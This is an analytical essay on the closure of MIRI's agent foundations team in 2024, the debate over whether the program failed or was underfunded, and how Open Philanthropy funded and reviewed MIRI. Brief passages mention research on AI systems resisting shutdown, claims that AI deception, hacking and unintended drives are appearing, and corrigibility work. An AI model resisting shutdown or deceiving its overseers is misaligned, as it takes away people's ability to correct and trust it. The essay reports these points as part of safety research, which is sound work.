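Bourgon had written in January that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programs and expanding its research team. In April, MIRI repeated that it still supported various technical programs, although its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change its new top priority. In June, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. According to Abram Demski, the decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, which suggests that the team's future was in doubt soon after the January update, if not before.

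According to the June newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that its work would produce useful results in time. The team's place at MIRI seems to have depended on their confidence, and they had been losing hope in alignment research for years.

MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it independent under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, but said that parting ways "made the most sense". They didn't say why they rejected the alternatives.

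When dissenting, Thiergart had already suggested one possible new focus, theory in support of regulation. But several people inside and outside MIRI told Demski he would do better to continue roughly what he had been doing. If they were right, redirecting the team would have used specialists on work that others could do as well or better.

MIRI's reasons for rejecting sponsorship are less clear. It already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and the agent foundations team would have had its own restricted funding. MIRI was not short of money either, since it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It may have wanted to save its managers' time, or to avoid hosting a program its leaders no longer believed in.

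Some outsiders thought a clean break was better for the team too. One had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research might be critical and should be ready for a time when AI could speed it up. After talking with the researchers, the writer concluded that they would be healthier in their own institution, where they could set their agendas and raise their own money. Another outsider pointed out that the researchers might now attract funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

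### What a pause is for

The main objection to the closure came from a reader in the LessWrong thread on the newsletter. The reader could see why agent foundations no longer fit an organization that campaigned for a pause, but argued that a pause is only useful because of what people do with the extra time. The reader asked why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor research on problems that someone will have to solve. Even if the plan is to wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up and become better researchers, the reader added, those children should inherit as much earlier work as possible.

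A MIRI staff member, apparently Rob Bensinger, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. He was glad the work existed. He divided possible projects into alignment work and other work, and into projects valuable without a pause and projects valuable with one. He said MIRI was open to all four kinds if it found something promising that suited it.

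His reply shows that MIRI hadn't given up on research altogether, but he doesn't explain why agent foundations fell short. The newsletter said that results would come too late, and a long pause would remove that problem. The leaders may have thought a pause too unlikely to plan around. Or they may have been relying on Yudkowsky and Soares's view that present-day people shouldn't be attempting alignment, in which case a pause wouldn't have saved the team. Nobody from MIRI answered another commenter, who asked which alignment projects would qualify and whether MIRI was holding itself to a higher standard than everyone else.

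Another commenter proposed maximizing the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. By that formula, a year's delay in which nobody does useful research is worth nothing. The formula also gives the extra time needed to make up for lost research. Suppose nine years remain, as in the median forecast, and 100 people are doing research that could solve the problem. If five of them stop, policy work has to gain about six months to make up for the loss. If only 20 people are doing such research, losing five slows progress by a quarter, and policy work has to gain three years.

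The field probably lost less than either figure when MIRI closed the team, because the researchers planned to continue independently. It still lost the months they spent on the decision and on looking for money, as well as a place where they worked together.

The length of the pause also matters. MIRI wanted a very long halt, and over several decades a new team would have ample time to spend 20 researcher-years relearning what the old one knew. In a three-year pause, relearning could take up most of the time. In the earlier example of a team that might be worth restarting, closing was expected to use the fewest resources if the chance of restarting was below 12.5%. If MIRI's leaders thought a pause was less likely than that, as their talk of "very unlikely" success suggests, they had a reasonable case for closing. But then they could not convincingly point to the pause when asked what would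 become of the research.

### Where the researchers went

Demski was without a job for a time before he found funding. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he writes that grants and donations covered his work for 2025 and 2026, and that he is raising money for 2027 on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. He still studies when one agent can trust another, including its own successors. In his 2024 paper, an agent could modify itself only through a special class of actions whose effects it knew for certain, whereas in his 2025 paper, *Communication & Trust*, any action can have some probability of disrupting the agent's own reasoning. He calls this an incremental improvement.

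Demski also mentors an agent foundations group at MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers. According to the program's *Abram Demski* page, he wants theory as well as experiments because an intelligent system can break patterns that had held reliably in earlier tests.

Garrabrant, first author on "Logical Induction", also left MIRI to work as an independent researcher. The listed mentors for AFFINE, a new seminar on alignment theory, include Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, but not Garrabrant. AFFINE held its first seminar from April 28 to May 28, 2026, in Hostačov, near Prague, and paid for participants' food and lodging.

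Thirty people attended. The organizers write in *AFFINE A Retrospective* that researchers still lack a satisfactory statement of the alignment problem, and that funding and status push newcomers toward narrower problems where they can show results within months. They told participants to look for better ways to frame the whole problem and to avoid anything they could make significant headway on in a month. Participants didn't entirely believe them, and one recalled that the organizers made everyone stop halfway through because participants were too focused on producing visible output.

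A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. These scores show that they valued the month, but don't measure whether any of them is closer to solving the problem. The organizers wrote that the best measure of success would be how freely people had thought, which they admitted they couldn't measure. A funder deciding when to stop supporting AFFINE would face the same difficulty as MIRI's donors.

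In a 2026 funding request, AFFINE asked for enough to pay its three core organizers minimum wage for two months while they prepared its next seminar and raised money for it. The organizers have scheduled that seminar for January, want to start a longer fellowship, and eventually hope to build a hub that creates and supports research organizations.

Other groups also support theoretical work. Dovetail, an agent foundations group, received a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and advertised a ten-week mathematics fellowship in 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the alignment theory startup Timaeus have formed a nonprofit called Sequent. They say that "alignment is not on track", which is close to MIRI's view, but they have responded by backing a range of under-resourced research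 ideas.

No single organization has replaced MIRI as the field's center, so nobody can close the whole program. Donors now decide separately whether to fund each researcher, seminar or fellowship. One funder's mistake does less damage this way, but nobody is responsible for reviewing what the field has tried and deciding whether the program is still worth pursuing.

The unsent open letter expressed the hope that agent foundations would be ready when AI could assist with research, and there are signs that this is starting to happen. The AFFINE organizers quote Demski as saying that, with Anthropic's Claude 4.8, he feels he can keep making progress in a way he couldn't before. The organizers also expect AI to stay better at solving well-specified problems than at finding the right questions, which would leave the hardest part of agent foundations to people.

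### What MIRI did with the freed effort

MIRI built a public communication team and a Technical Governance Team, which researches how governments could control dangerous AI. By June 2024 the governance team had commented on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on a proposal by four senators for managing extreme AI risks. By May 2025 it had published its own research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. This work is part of what Thiergart had asked for, but MIRI's theorists don't have a central role in it.

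A member of MIRI's communications team told the forum user Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, but much less than before. One example is Max Harms's work on training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal. MIRI also did some work in Washington, within the legal limits on lobbying by charities. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods.

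Under its new strategy, MIRI projected spending of $5.6 million in 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, more than it spent in 2019, when it was hiring researchers quickly. It didn't know whether the funders of its alignment research would also pay for communications and policy.

At the end of 2024, a reader complained that MIRI's annual update contained barely any details of what it had done that year. A member of the communications team agreed, explained that much of the year had gone into hiring and long projects, and said it was reasonable for donors to wait for a proper fundraiser. A year of preparation is normal for a new program, but in its two 2024 updates MIRI did not name a result, such as a government formally proposing a halt, or a date by which its leaders would judge whether the policy work was succeeding. MIRI's second research program, begun in 2017, also had no condition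 for stopping, but it did have a review date.

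## Did MIRI's program fail, or was it underfunded?

People who know MIRI's agent foundations program well still disagree about how to judge it. Its leaders say the work went too slowly to matter, while one employee considers it a clear success. Others say funders never paid for a serious attempt, or that MIRI picked the wrong kind of theory. A donor considering similar research has to choose among these accounts, because each gives a different reason to fund it or refuse.

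### The verdict of MIRI's leaders

Soares's phrase "largely failed" is easy to misapply, because in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) it describes only the undisclosed program.

The leaders' judgment of agent foundations came later and was mostly about speed. In January 2024 MIRI wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what the problem required, "including at MIRI". By the end of that year, MIRI said alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In a MIRI staff member's account of the leaders' thinking around 2022, Soares and Yudkowsky thought the projects had produced some results, but too slowly for MIRI's research to be a likely part of how humanity survives.

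By this standard, a good theorem counts for little unless it helps people align the first AGI systems. The standard is reasonable for an institute that exists to make AGI go well. But MIRI's leaders think nearly all alignment research fails to meet it, so their verdict doesn't help a donor choose between agent foundations and other alignment work.

A former researcher on the agenda is harsher, saying that the team was trying to complete a formal theory of rational thought, precise enough to write as a program, and made some progress but never came close. In the researcher's view, the closure in 2024 removed any doubt that the project had failed. The researcher sees two possible explanations. MIRI may have had mostly the right starting ideas but the wrong plan for finishing them, which was to hire strong mathematicians and computer scientists. Or the ideas themselves may have been wrong, in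 which case better hiring wouldn't have helped. One reader replied that a team of about ten had done far better in ten years than anyone should have expected.

### The case that it succeeded

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote that the agent foundations team felt to him like "a slam dunk at the time", though he said he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky, Soares or Bourgon. His reasons were that the team produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas have become foundational to how people discuss agency in AI. Since he wrote "at the time", he could still think MIRI was right to stop in 2024.

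According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI also aimed from 2013 to get the young alignment field outside MIRI off to a good start. Sabien's case is strongest here, because some people with no tie to MIRI are using the team's ideas, as we would expect if he is right. Researchers who now test whether AI systems resist shutdown cite the 2015 paper on corrigibility. According to a review by MIRI, a philosophy journal accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein. Richard Ngo's *What Just Happened* (2026), a history of the alignment field, mentions one unnamed logic professor who thought that a 2013 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, on defining truth in probabilistic logic, belonged in every logic textbook.

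The evidence that these ideas help with alignment is much weaker. One early contributor, whom the paper on cooperating programs credits for its main result, commented on Ngo's post that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are building now. The commenter calls the subject "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but dislikes overselling it. This person and Sabien could agree about the quality of every paper the team wrote.

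### The case that it was too small

Ngo, who once worked at DeepMind and now does agent foundations research, gives the fullest argument that MIRI was underfunded. He writes that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million, so MIRI got less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety. He thinks MIRI had shown how well it understood the problem by warning about AGI long before most experts took it seriously, and that a funder of long shots should have given it more than it could use. Instead, as the rest of the field grew, MIRI became a small part of the field it had founded. In his view, Open Philanthropy's choices also shaped what people came to mean by "AI alignment".

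Ngo admits that he could be seen as arguing for his own field, but adds that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only two years ago. His argument from MIRI's foresight has a gap, because seeing a danger early is good evidence of judgment about the danger but weaker evidence that the same people can solve a hard mathematical problem.

Ngo quotes Yudkowsky as calling it a "huge, huge mistake" that people didn't spend more on alignment when it was small, weird and unproven. Yudkowsky thought no amount of later money could repair the damage. Ngo isn't sure which period he meant or whom he blamed. If Yudkowsky is right, MIRI could have been badly short of money in its early years even though it later had millions in reserve. Researchers hired in 2014 could have trained others by 2020, and a donation in 2020 couldn't make up for that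 lost time.

The amount of work supports part of this case. MIRI's published staff totals don't show how many people worked on agent foundations each year. The reader's estimate of about ten people over ten years comes to about 100 researcher-years, which is probably too high because MIRI gave much of its attention to other programs after 2016. If the true figure is between 50 and 100, the chance that an approach is sound in the invented example falls from 20% to between 16% and 13%. So the program's failure to solve alignment is only weak evidence that its ideas were wrong.

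But a program can be underfunded and still be almost certain to fail. In 2016, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which it thought would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. In the invented example, five more people for two years, or 10 researcher-years, would add about a 1% chance of a breakthrough, more than twice the alternative's 0.4%. If the real figures were anything like these, refusing the grant was a mistake, but making it would hardly have changed the likely outcome. Ngo's argument therefore has to rest on a much larger and longer effort, or on how early money would have affected the field's growth.

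Some readers of Ngo's post doubt that faster progress would have been good. One asked what discovery in agent foundations could help alignment without also helping people build more powerful AI. Ngo's intuition is that this work favors alignment much more than other research does, but he concedes he still has to explain why.

### Shortages of money, people and attention

MIRI was probably short of money in 2016. That autumn, it set a basic fundraising target of $750,000 and wasn't sure of reaching it, partly because a few regular donors were giving less than usual. Open Philanthropy's estimate also suggests that MIRI could have hired more researchers if it had been able to pay them.

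The shortage ended soon afterwards. MIRI's yearly spending grew by $5.6 million between 2017 and 2020, nearly four times the yearly amount that Open Philanthropy had declined to give. The table combines the earlier figures with those from MIRI's 2024 year-end update, which gives only a range for 2021 and 2023.

| Year | Spending | Formal fundraiser | Main use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Yes | Agent foundations and the first undisclosed projects |
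| 2018 | $3.5 million | Yes | Expanding the undisclosed program |
| 2019 | About $6 million | Yes | Expanding the undisclosed program |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | No | The undisclosed program, until MIRI scaled it back |
| 2021 | $5.4–7.7 million | No | Looking for a new plan, with less support for both programs |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | No | The same |
| 2023 | $5.4–7.7 million | No | Turning to policy and communications |
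| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | No | Hiring for the new teams |

Most of the research positions MIRI added between 2017 and 2020 were for engineers on the undisclosed program, which MIRI called its largest focus. The leaders spent most of the additional money on another idea, so the growth in MIRI's budget never tested whether agent foundations would have gone faster with more people.

In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. It spent at least $1 million more than it received, yet it skipped its winter fundraiser and held none in the next four years. MIRI explained that it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research while it reconsidered its strategy. It had planned a 2024 fundraiser but dropped it because its reserves were larger than they usually were when it asked donors for money.

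Those reserves came to $16 million. Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate implies $250,000 to $375,000 a year per added researcher, so a team of five would have cost at most $1.9 million a year. Even if costs had risen by half since then, $16 million would have paid for the team for more than five years. MIRI would have had to give up other plans to do this, but being unable to pay five mathematicians was not why it closed the team.

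By around 2022, MIRI was short of people whose ideas its leaders believed in. A staff member wrote around that time that MIRI's top hiring priority was people who could produce promising new alignment ideas, and that such people seemed rare. MIRI was also trying to make sure that any idea with even a tiny chance of working got funded, at MIRI or elsewhere. The shortage depended partly on the leaders' taste, since they were pessimistic about most of what other researchers proposed.

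People also disagree about what MIRI would have done with more money in 2016. In a comment on Ngo's post, Wei Dai, an early contributor to the decision theory behind the program, argues that a bigger grant would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. He cites what a former employee told him and MIRI's stated plan from around 2013, which he doesn't remember MIRI clearly retracting until much later. He also says that by 2016 MIRI was moving toward a more limited kind of AGI, which it hoped could prevent others from building dangerous systems.

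Ngo replied that the plan would fail gracefully because its first step was to solve agent foundations. If MIRI never got past that step, it would only have produced mathematics. He is right about what happened before 2017, but MIRI then moved toward engineering. Extra money in 2016 would probably have gone partly to agent foundations and partly to whatever MIRI tried next.

### Whether another theory of agency would have done better

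Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on infra-Bayesianism MIRI helped fund, thinks MIRI gave up on theory because it had chosen the wrong tools. In her view, its researchers relied heavily on logic and on diagrams of cause and effect, and mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of how a system improves with data. MIRI also recruited people who already accepted its methods, which she suspects led to groupthink. When the work went slowly, its leaders concluded that the problem was close to hopeless. Kosoy was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, estimating the overall chance of success at roughly 30%, though she hadn't worked hard on the number. She also thought researchers would more likely than not have a pretty good theory of modern neural networks within a decade.

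Yudkowsky disagreed with her account, saying that MIRI had chosen problems on which inexperienced researchers could recognize a wrong answer, because vaguer work let bad solutions get past its critics. He also said the early problems were partly training for harder ones. Kosoy replied that if so, they had served their purpose and MIRI should have moved on to the harder problems. She also pointed out that people had built game theory, information theory and the theory of computation from vague concepts with little data, so she saw no reason for such deep pessimism.

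Her criticism is a good explanation for the narrow range of people MIRI hired, but a less convincing one for the whole program, because MIRI funded her work and infra-Bayesianism is itself an attempt to extend learning theory.

If MIRI's choice of tools was the main obstacle, theories built around learning should be getting further. One of Ngo's commenters lists several lines of research that seem real to them:

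- Computational mechanics studies what a system has to remember about the past in order to predict the future.
- Singular learning theory uses geometry to explain which solutions a neural network settles on as it trains.
- Some researchers are developing a game theory for many interacting AI systems.
- Others use diagrams of cause and effect to define what an agent is.

The commenter says that none of this is ready for use in actual AI systems. So far, the newer theories share the main weakness of the old one. But they are younger, and researchers can check their predictions on existing neural networks, so it is too early to say that they will do no better.

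Ngo counts some of this progress, at least the game theory and the work on defining agents, as agent foundations. He points out that the field has given agent foundations far less money and attention than work on existing models. Nobody disputes the results. They are evidence that the subject was worth funding if Ngo classifies them correctly, but evidence for Kosoy's view that MIRI looked in the wrong place if they belong to learning theory or economics.

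A large, well-funded agent foundations group would be a fairer comparison for MIRI, but none seems to exist. A 2025 count found eight people at the three organizations working on the subject. The Alignment Research Center also does theory, but on a different problem, so its results would be weak evidence of whether MIRI needed more staff.

### Critics who think the assumptions were wrong

Some critics think no budget could have made the program succeed, because its picture of an ideal reasoner has too little to do with real minds. One of Ngo's commenters suspects that intelligence is too complicated for a theory as neat as those in physics. If so, any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions, and studying human intelligence closely would be more useful.

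Ngo replied that someone could have said the same about motion before Newton, about life before Darwin, or about calculation before Turing. The best theories are so simple that almost nobody could imagine them beforehand, so a subject that looks messy may only be poorly understood. He admits that some fields have stayed messy. He chose his examples to show that such theories are possible, so all of them are successes. They don't show how often a confusing subject turns out to have a simple theory, which a funder would want to know.

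Another commenter argued that theory often has to wait for engineering, since people built steam engines more than a century before they had a science of thermodynamics. A third disputed this history, saying that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat, and Thomas Savery's earlier one on the research of Denis Papin. But the third commenter agreed that Black and Papin were closer to experimenters than to modern theorists. If the comparison fits AI, it supports research that alternates between theory and work on real systems, which agent foundations researchers had little opportunity to do in 2014.

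A more specific criticism is that modern neural networks made the program irrelevant. The program studied agents that have explicit goals and reason by proof or by probabilities over statements, which is not how trained networks work. Christiano had long argued that AGI might come from scaling up existing methods, without any new understanding of intelligence. He called this "prosaic AGI". One commenter says his view has held up better than anyone else's.

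Ngo concedes that, as predicted, developers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he distinguishes predicting that developers will build AGI this way from believing that alignment researchers should work the same way. Recent incidents in which AI systems hacked real organizations make him doubt that that research strategy has succeeded.

MIRI's defenders think any system powerful enough to do what people most want from AI would be very hard to align. They say the system's design was never central to their argument, though they think neural networks make the problem worse because nobody designs their inner workings. Sabien adds that MIRI's predictions are coming true, including those about deception, hacking and drives that nobody intended.

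This is a good defense of MIRI's warnings but not of its mathematics, because a person could accept every warning without relying on results like those in "Logical Induction". MIRI seems to have accepted part of the criticism in 2017, when it began looking for a replacement for gradient descent. If all AGI systems turn out to be trained networks, agent foundations can still help people specify what they want from those systems, as the corrigibility paper did for the shutdown button, but it doesn't tell developers how to train a network to behave that way.

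### Whether it ran out of time

The most generous explanation is that the program was sound but had too little time before AGI. MIRI nearly says this in its 2024 strategy, where it doubts that technical alignment research will succeed in time unless policy work gives the field longer. On this view, the research could have failed without anyone making a mistake.

A commenter on Ngo's post says that the early arrival of language models took "serial research time" away from the field. Some research steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished, so adding people speeds up only the steps that can be done in parallel. Whether more money could have made up for the lost time depends on how much of agent foundations has to be done in sequence.

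Of the five problem areas that the program worked on, only logical uncertainty has something close to a solution, after about 11 years. As a crude estimate, the other four would take 44 more years at the same pace if they were equally hard. MIRI's researchers had a median forecast of nine years in 2023, so the program would have needed about five times as many productive researchers to finish in time. For a team of five, that means 25 people, about three times the number at agent foundations organizations in 2025. If researchers can work on the four areas separately, the program was too small and too late for the same reason, a shortage of researchers. If each area depends on the one before, even a hundred researchers might not have been enough.

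The true outlook was probably worse. Logical induction dates from 2016. The next eight years brought new frameworks but no comparable solution, although MIRI was giving the subject less attention by then. MIRI also never claimed in its agenda that solving these problems would be enough to align an AI system.

According to one commenter, Yudkowsky said in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015", which the commenter takes to mean he realized that year that superintelligence would arrive before a solution to alignment. If so, the underfunding that he calls a huge mistake probably happened earlier, because by 2016 he would already have thought that more money was unlikely to be enough.

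If time was the only problem, the former team's research should speed up as AI tools improve, or succeed if governments delay AGI. Demski says AI now helps him keep making progress, but he is one researcher judging his own work. Nobody has yet published a major result that would show whether the old program was only a few years short.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Sabien and MIRI's leaders can reach different verdicts without disagreeing about any fact. Sabien judges the team by the quality of its research and its influence on other people's thinking, while the leaders judge it by whether it improved humanity's chances in time. Sabien also judges decisions separately from their outcomes, calling another MIRI research push, in 2020 and 2021, the right bet even though it "didn't pan out". After reading the same papers, a donor who wants better mathematics of agency could accept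 Sabien's verdict and pay for more, while a donor who wants results before AGI arrives has reason to accept the leaders' verdict.

Ngo and the commenter who listed the newer theories disagree partly about classification, because they credit some of the same results to different approaches. They also disagree about whether such theories will eventually help people align trained neural networks. Experiments on more capable models could answer that question within a few years, however the theories are classified.

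The dispute about underfunding depends mostly on facts that outsiders can't observe: how many good researchers MIRI could have hired before 2017, whether its leaders would have kept them on agent foundations, and whether more people would have sped up the work. MIRI could narrow the dispute, though not settle it, by publishing how many people worked on agent foundations each year and how many strong candidates it turned away because it couldn't pay them.

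## What funders could know about MIRI's progress

Only the people inside MIRI knew how the work was going, so its funders had the same difficulty as everyone who now argues about its budget. A researcher on a theory program sees each failed attempt and knows how much hope is left, while a funder sees a yearly report, a few papers and some conversations. Researchers also have reasons to continue past the point where a fully informed funder would stop. They may lose their jobs and some of their reputation if the program ends, and most of them chose the subject because they believe in it.

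Open Philanthropy worked harder than most funders to assess MIRI's progress. Between 2016 and 2020 it made four grants for MIRI's general support, worth $14.6 million in total, and published its reasons.

| Award date | Amount | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Strong doubts about the research, outweighed by uncertainty about those doubts and by MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem |
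| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive expert review of logical induction, and less worry that a large grant would look like an endorsement |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years, including money added that November | Much the same pros and cons as before, with a committee setting the amount |
| February 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The same |

### The 2016 review

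Before its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It preferred results by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Eight outside academics and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

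The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This warning has proved sound, since every leading AI system now comes from deep learning.

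Open Philanthropy had also asked MIRI to predict the reviews. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published the predictions he had sent. For a paper on assigning probabilities to logical statements, he gave a 20% chance of a good outside review, 60% of a lukewarm one and 20% of a bad one. He gave a paper on software for checking proofs only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it got the best one.

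MIRI argued that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, lukewarm reviews were only weak evidence that it was failing. Suppose a good program has a 20% chance of impressing a reviewer and a poor one has a 10% chance. An unimpressed reviewer then multiplies the odds that the program is good by only 0.89 (80% divided by 90%), while an impressed one doubles them. But a funder who accepts this argument gives up one of the few ways outsiders could notice a failing program, and should ask for another test. Soares proposed judging MIRI by its future record of solving its problems, which would take years to build up.

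The review also missed information that MIRI's researchers had. Soares considered two of the papers a single result. One gave a way to respect logical relationships between statements, the other gave a way to learn from observed patterns, and surprisingly, the simplest versions of the two methods conflicted. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, but the reviewers assessed the papers separately. Logical induction was also among the five results, but MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw it, so the outside academics never judged the program's best work.

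In an email written before the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that techniques useful for a safe AI would probably have simple cores that seem obvious afterwards, and that the hardest-looking proofs marked places where MIRI was "flailing around". If he was right, a reviewer who asks how hard a result was to prove may rate the least useful work highest. His point is plausible, but it leaves a funder with no quick way to tell which simple ideas matter.

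Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the amount that best expressed its attitude. It said in advance that there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and that it expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To renew at that point, it would probably need a clearer case for the agenda, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. This was close to a stopping rule, although the last condition was broad enough to justify renewal on almost any grounds.

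### One review changes the funder's mind

The renewal came early and was much larger. After MIRI published logical induction, Open Philanthropy got a very positive review from a machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation and cared about AI safety. It had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it skeptical, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, the kind of case a funder of long shots looks for.

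A single enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder has asked many people. If mediocre work has a 10% chance of exciting any one expert, it has a 65% chance of exciting at least one of ten. Open Philanthropy had consulted a dozen reviewers by 2016. However, the new reviewer was judging a much better result than the papers they had read, so updating on the new review was probably justified.

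The larger problem was that the best evidence about one program helped MIRI get money for another that no outside reviewer had assessed. The review covered agent foundations, but the grant was for general support, so MIRI was free to spend it on the undisclosed program it had already begun. Most of MIRI's growth over the next three years went to that program.

The grant also weakened the planned reassessment. Open Philanthropy had expected to look at MIRI again in depth in the autumn of 2018, but the grant ran for three years, so two years of funding remained then.

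### Larger grants and less information

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. Open Philanthropy made two grants to MIRI after that date, totaling $10.4 million of the $14.6 million it gave overall, and explained each in only a few sentences. In 2019 it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and it repeated this almost word for word in 2020.

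For both grants, a committee of staff and outside advisers set the amount. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Each grant was the average of the amounts they proposed. Members may also have had unpublished information about MIRI. But Open Philanthropy admitted that it was giving these organizations less oversight than it wanted, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. It ended the committee in February 2022.

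Averaging members' proposals is a reasonable way to choose the size of a grant but a poor way to end one. If three members propose $0, $2 million and $7 million, the grant is $3 million. Because nobody can propose a negative amount, the average reaches zero only if every member proposes zero. Such a committee can gradually reduce a program's funding but will almost never end it, even when most members have lost faith in the program.

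Another check, the need for support from other donors, weakened in the same period. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI told donors in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that any increase would depend on enough outside support to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half. By 2020 that share was roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, according to MIRI (2020). The other grants MIRI announced at the same time were small: $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

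### The researchers report the failure themselves

MIRI's leaders themselves told funders about its poor progress. In December 2019 they told donors that their concrete results were disappointing, and two months later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant. In April 2020 MIRI said that its new grants put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team. In December 2020 Soares announced that the undisclosed program had largely failed.

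In the same December post, MIRI reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy for the year. This was half of a two-year total of $8.76 million, made up of the new $7.7 million grant and about $1.06 million left from the 2019 grant. MIRI therefore had another year of support already promised when it announced the failure.

The grant was for general support, which probably made honesty easier. MIRI could end the program without returning the money or dismissing everyone, and could pay its leaders to look for a new plan. If Open Philanthropy had restricted the money to the undisclosed research, the same announcement would have put MIRI's income at risk. The leaders also had their own reason to stop, since they thought time was short and wanted to spend it on something better.

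MIRI's admission of failure doesn't show that researchers can always be trusted to report failure, because outsiders don't hear from leaders who hide their doubts. MIRI also reported its verdict without the evidence for it, and nothing in Open Philanthropy's public explanations would have let another donor reach that verdict sooner.

### When the researcher controls the money

In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) model the problem of paying for research that the funder can't judge. The project may take a long time or never succeed, and the entrepreneur doing the work can divert the investor's money to other uses. Each round of funding spent on the project without success makes it look less promising.

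To keep the entrepreneur from diverting money, the investor has to promise them a share of any success that is worth at least as much as they could divert. This makes the project more expensive to fund than if the investor did the work personally. As the odds of success fall, the expected payoff eventually covers the cost of the work but not the entrepreneur's share as well, so funding stops too early.

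In the invented example, if the researchers can't divert any money, the funder should continue while another 10 researcher-years have at least a 0.4% chance of success, which means stopping after about 206 researcher-years. If the researchers could divert all of the money for their own benefit, the funder would need to promise them as much again. The threshold would double to 0.8%, and funding would stop after about 53 researcher-years. If diverted money were worth only half as much to them, the threshold would be 0.6% and funding would stop after about 118 researcher-years.

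Bergemann and Hege compare investors who can see how the entrepreneur spends the money with investors who can't. Over time, investors who can see the spending release money more slowly, while the others release it faster. Both stop funding too early. Investors who can see the spending can't credibly threaten to cut off a project that is still worth funding, while the others have to pay more because of what the entrepreneur may be hiding. For example, an entrepreneur who secretly spent this year's money elsewhere knows that the idea is still untested, while the investor thinks it has failed another test.

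Like the entrepreneur, MIRI controlled its own spending on work that its main funder mostly couldn't see. Open Philanthropy's yearly support also grew as the work became more private, as in the version where the investor can't see the spending. This resemblance is probably a coincidence, because Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for the increases. Nobody has suggested that MIRI's staff diverted money for themselves. The nearest equivalent in a theory program looks harmless, such as spending a grant on the questions the researchers most enjoy.

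The main mismatch is that a funder of alignment research can't pay researchers with a share of the success, because a solution would benefit nearly everyone but probably earn its discoverers little. The funder has to rely on the researchers' own desire to solve the problem. MIRI's staff had a strong desire to solve it, so excessive enthusiasm is a bigger concern than cheating.

### When the researcher is overeager

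*Dynamic delegation of experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies that second problem. A funder delegates experiments to a researcher who has a private estimate of how good the project is. The researcher values success more than the funder does, and so wants to go on longer. The funder can't pay for results and can only limit what the researcher may do.

The funder's best rule is a cutoff. She chooses a starting estimate, lowers it as time passes without success, raises it after each success, and makes the researcher stop when it falls to a set level. The researcher can always stop sooner. In practice this is a sliding deadline, which the funder sets at the start and postpones after each success.

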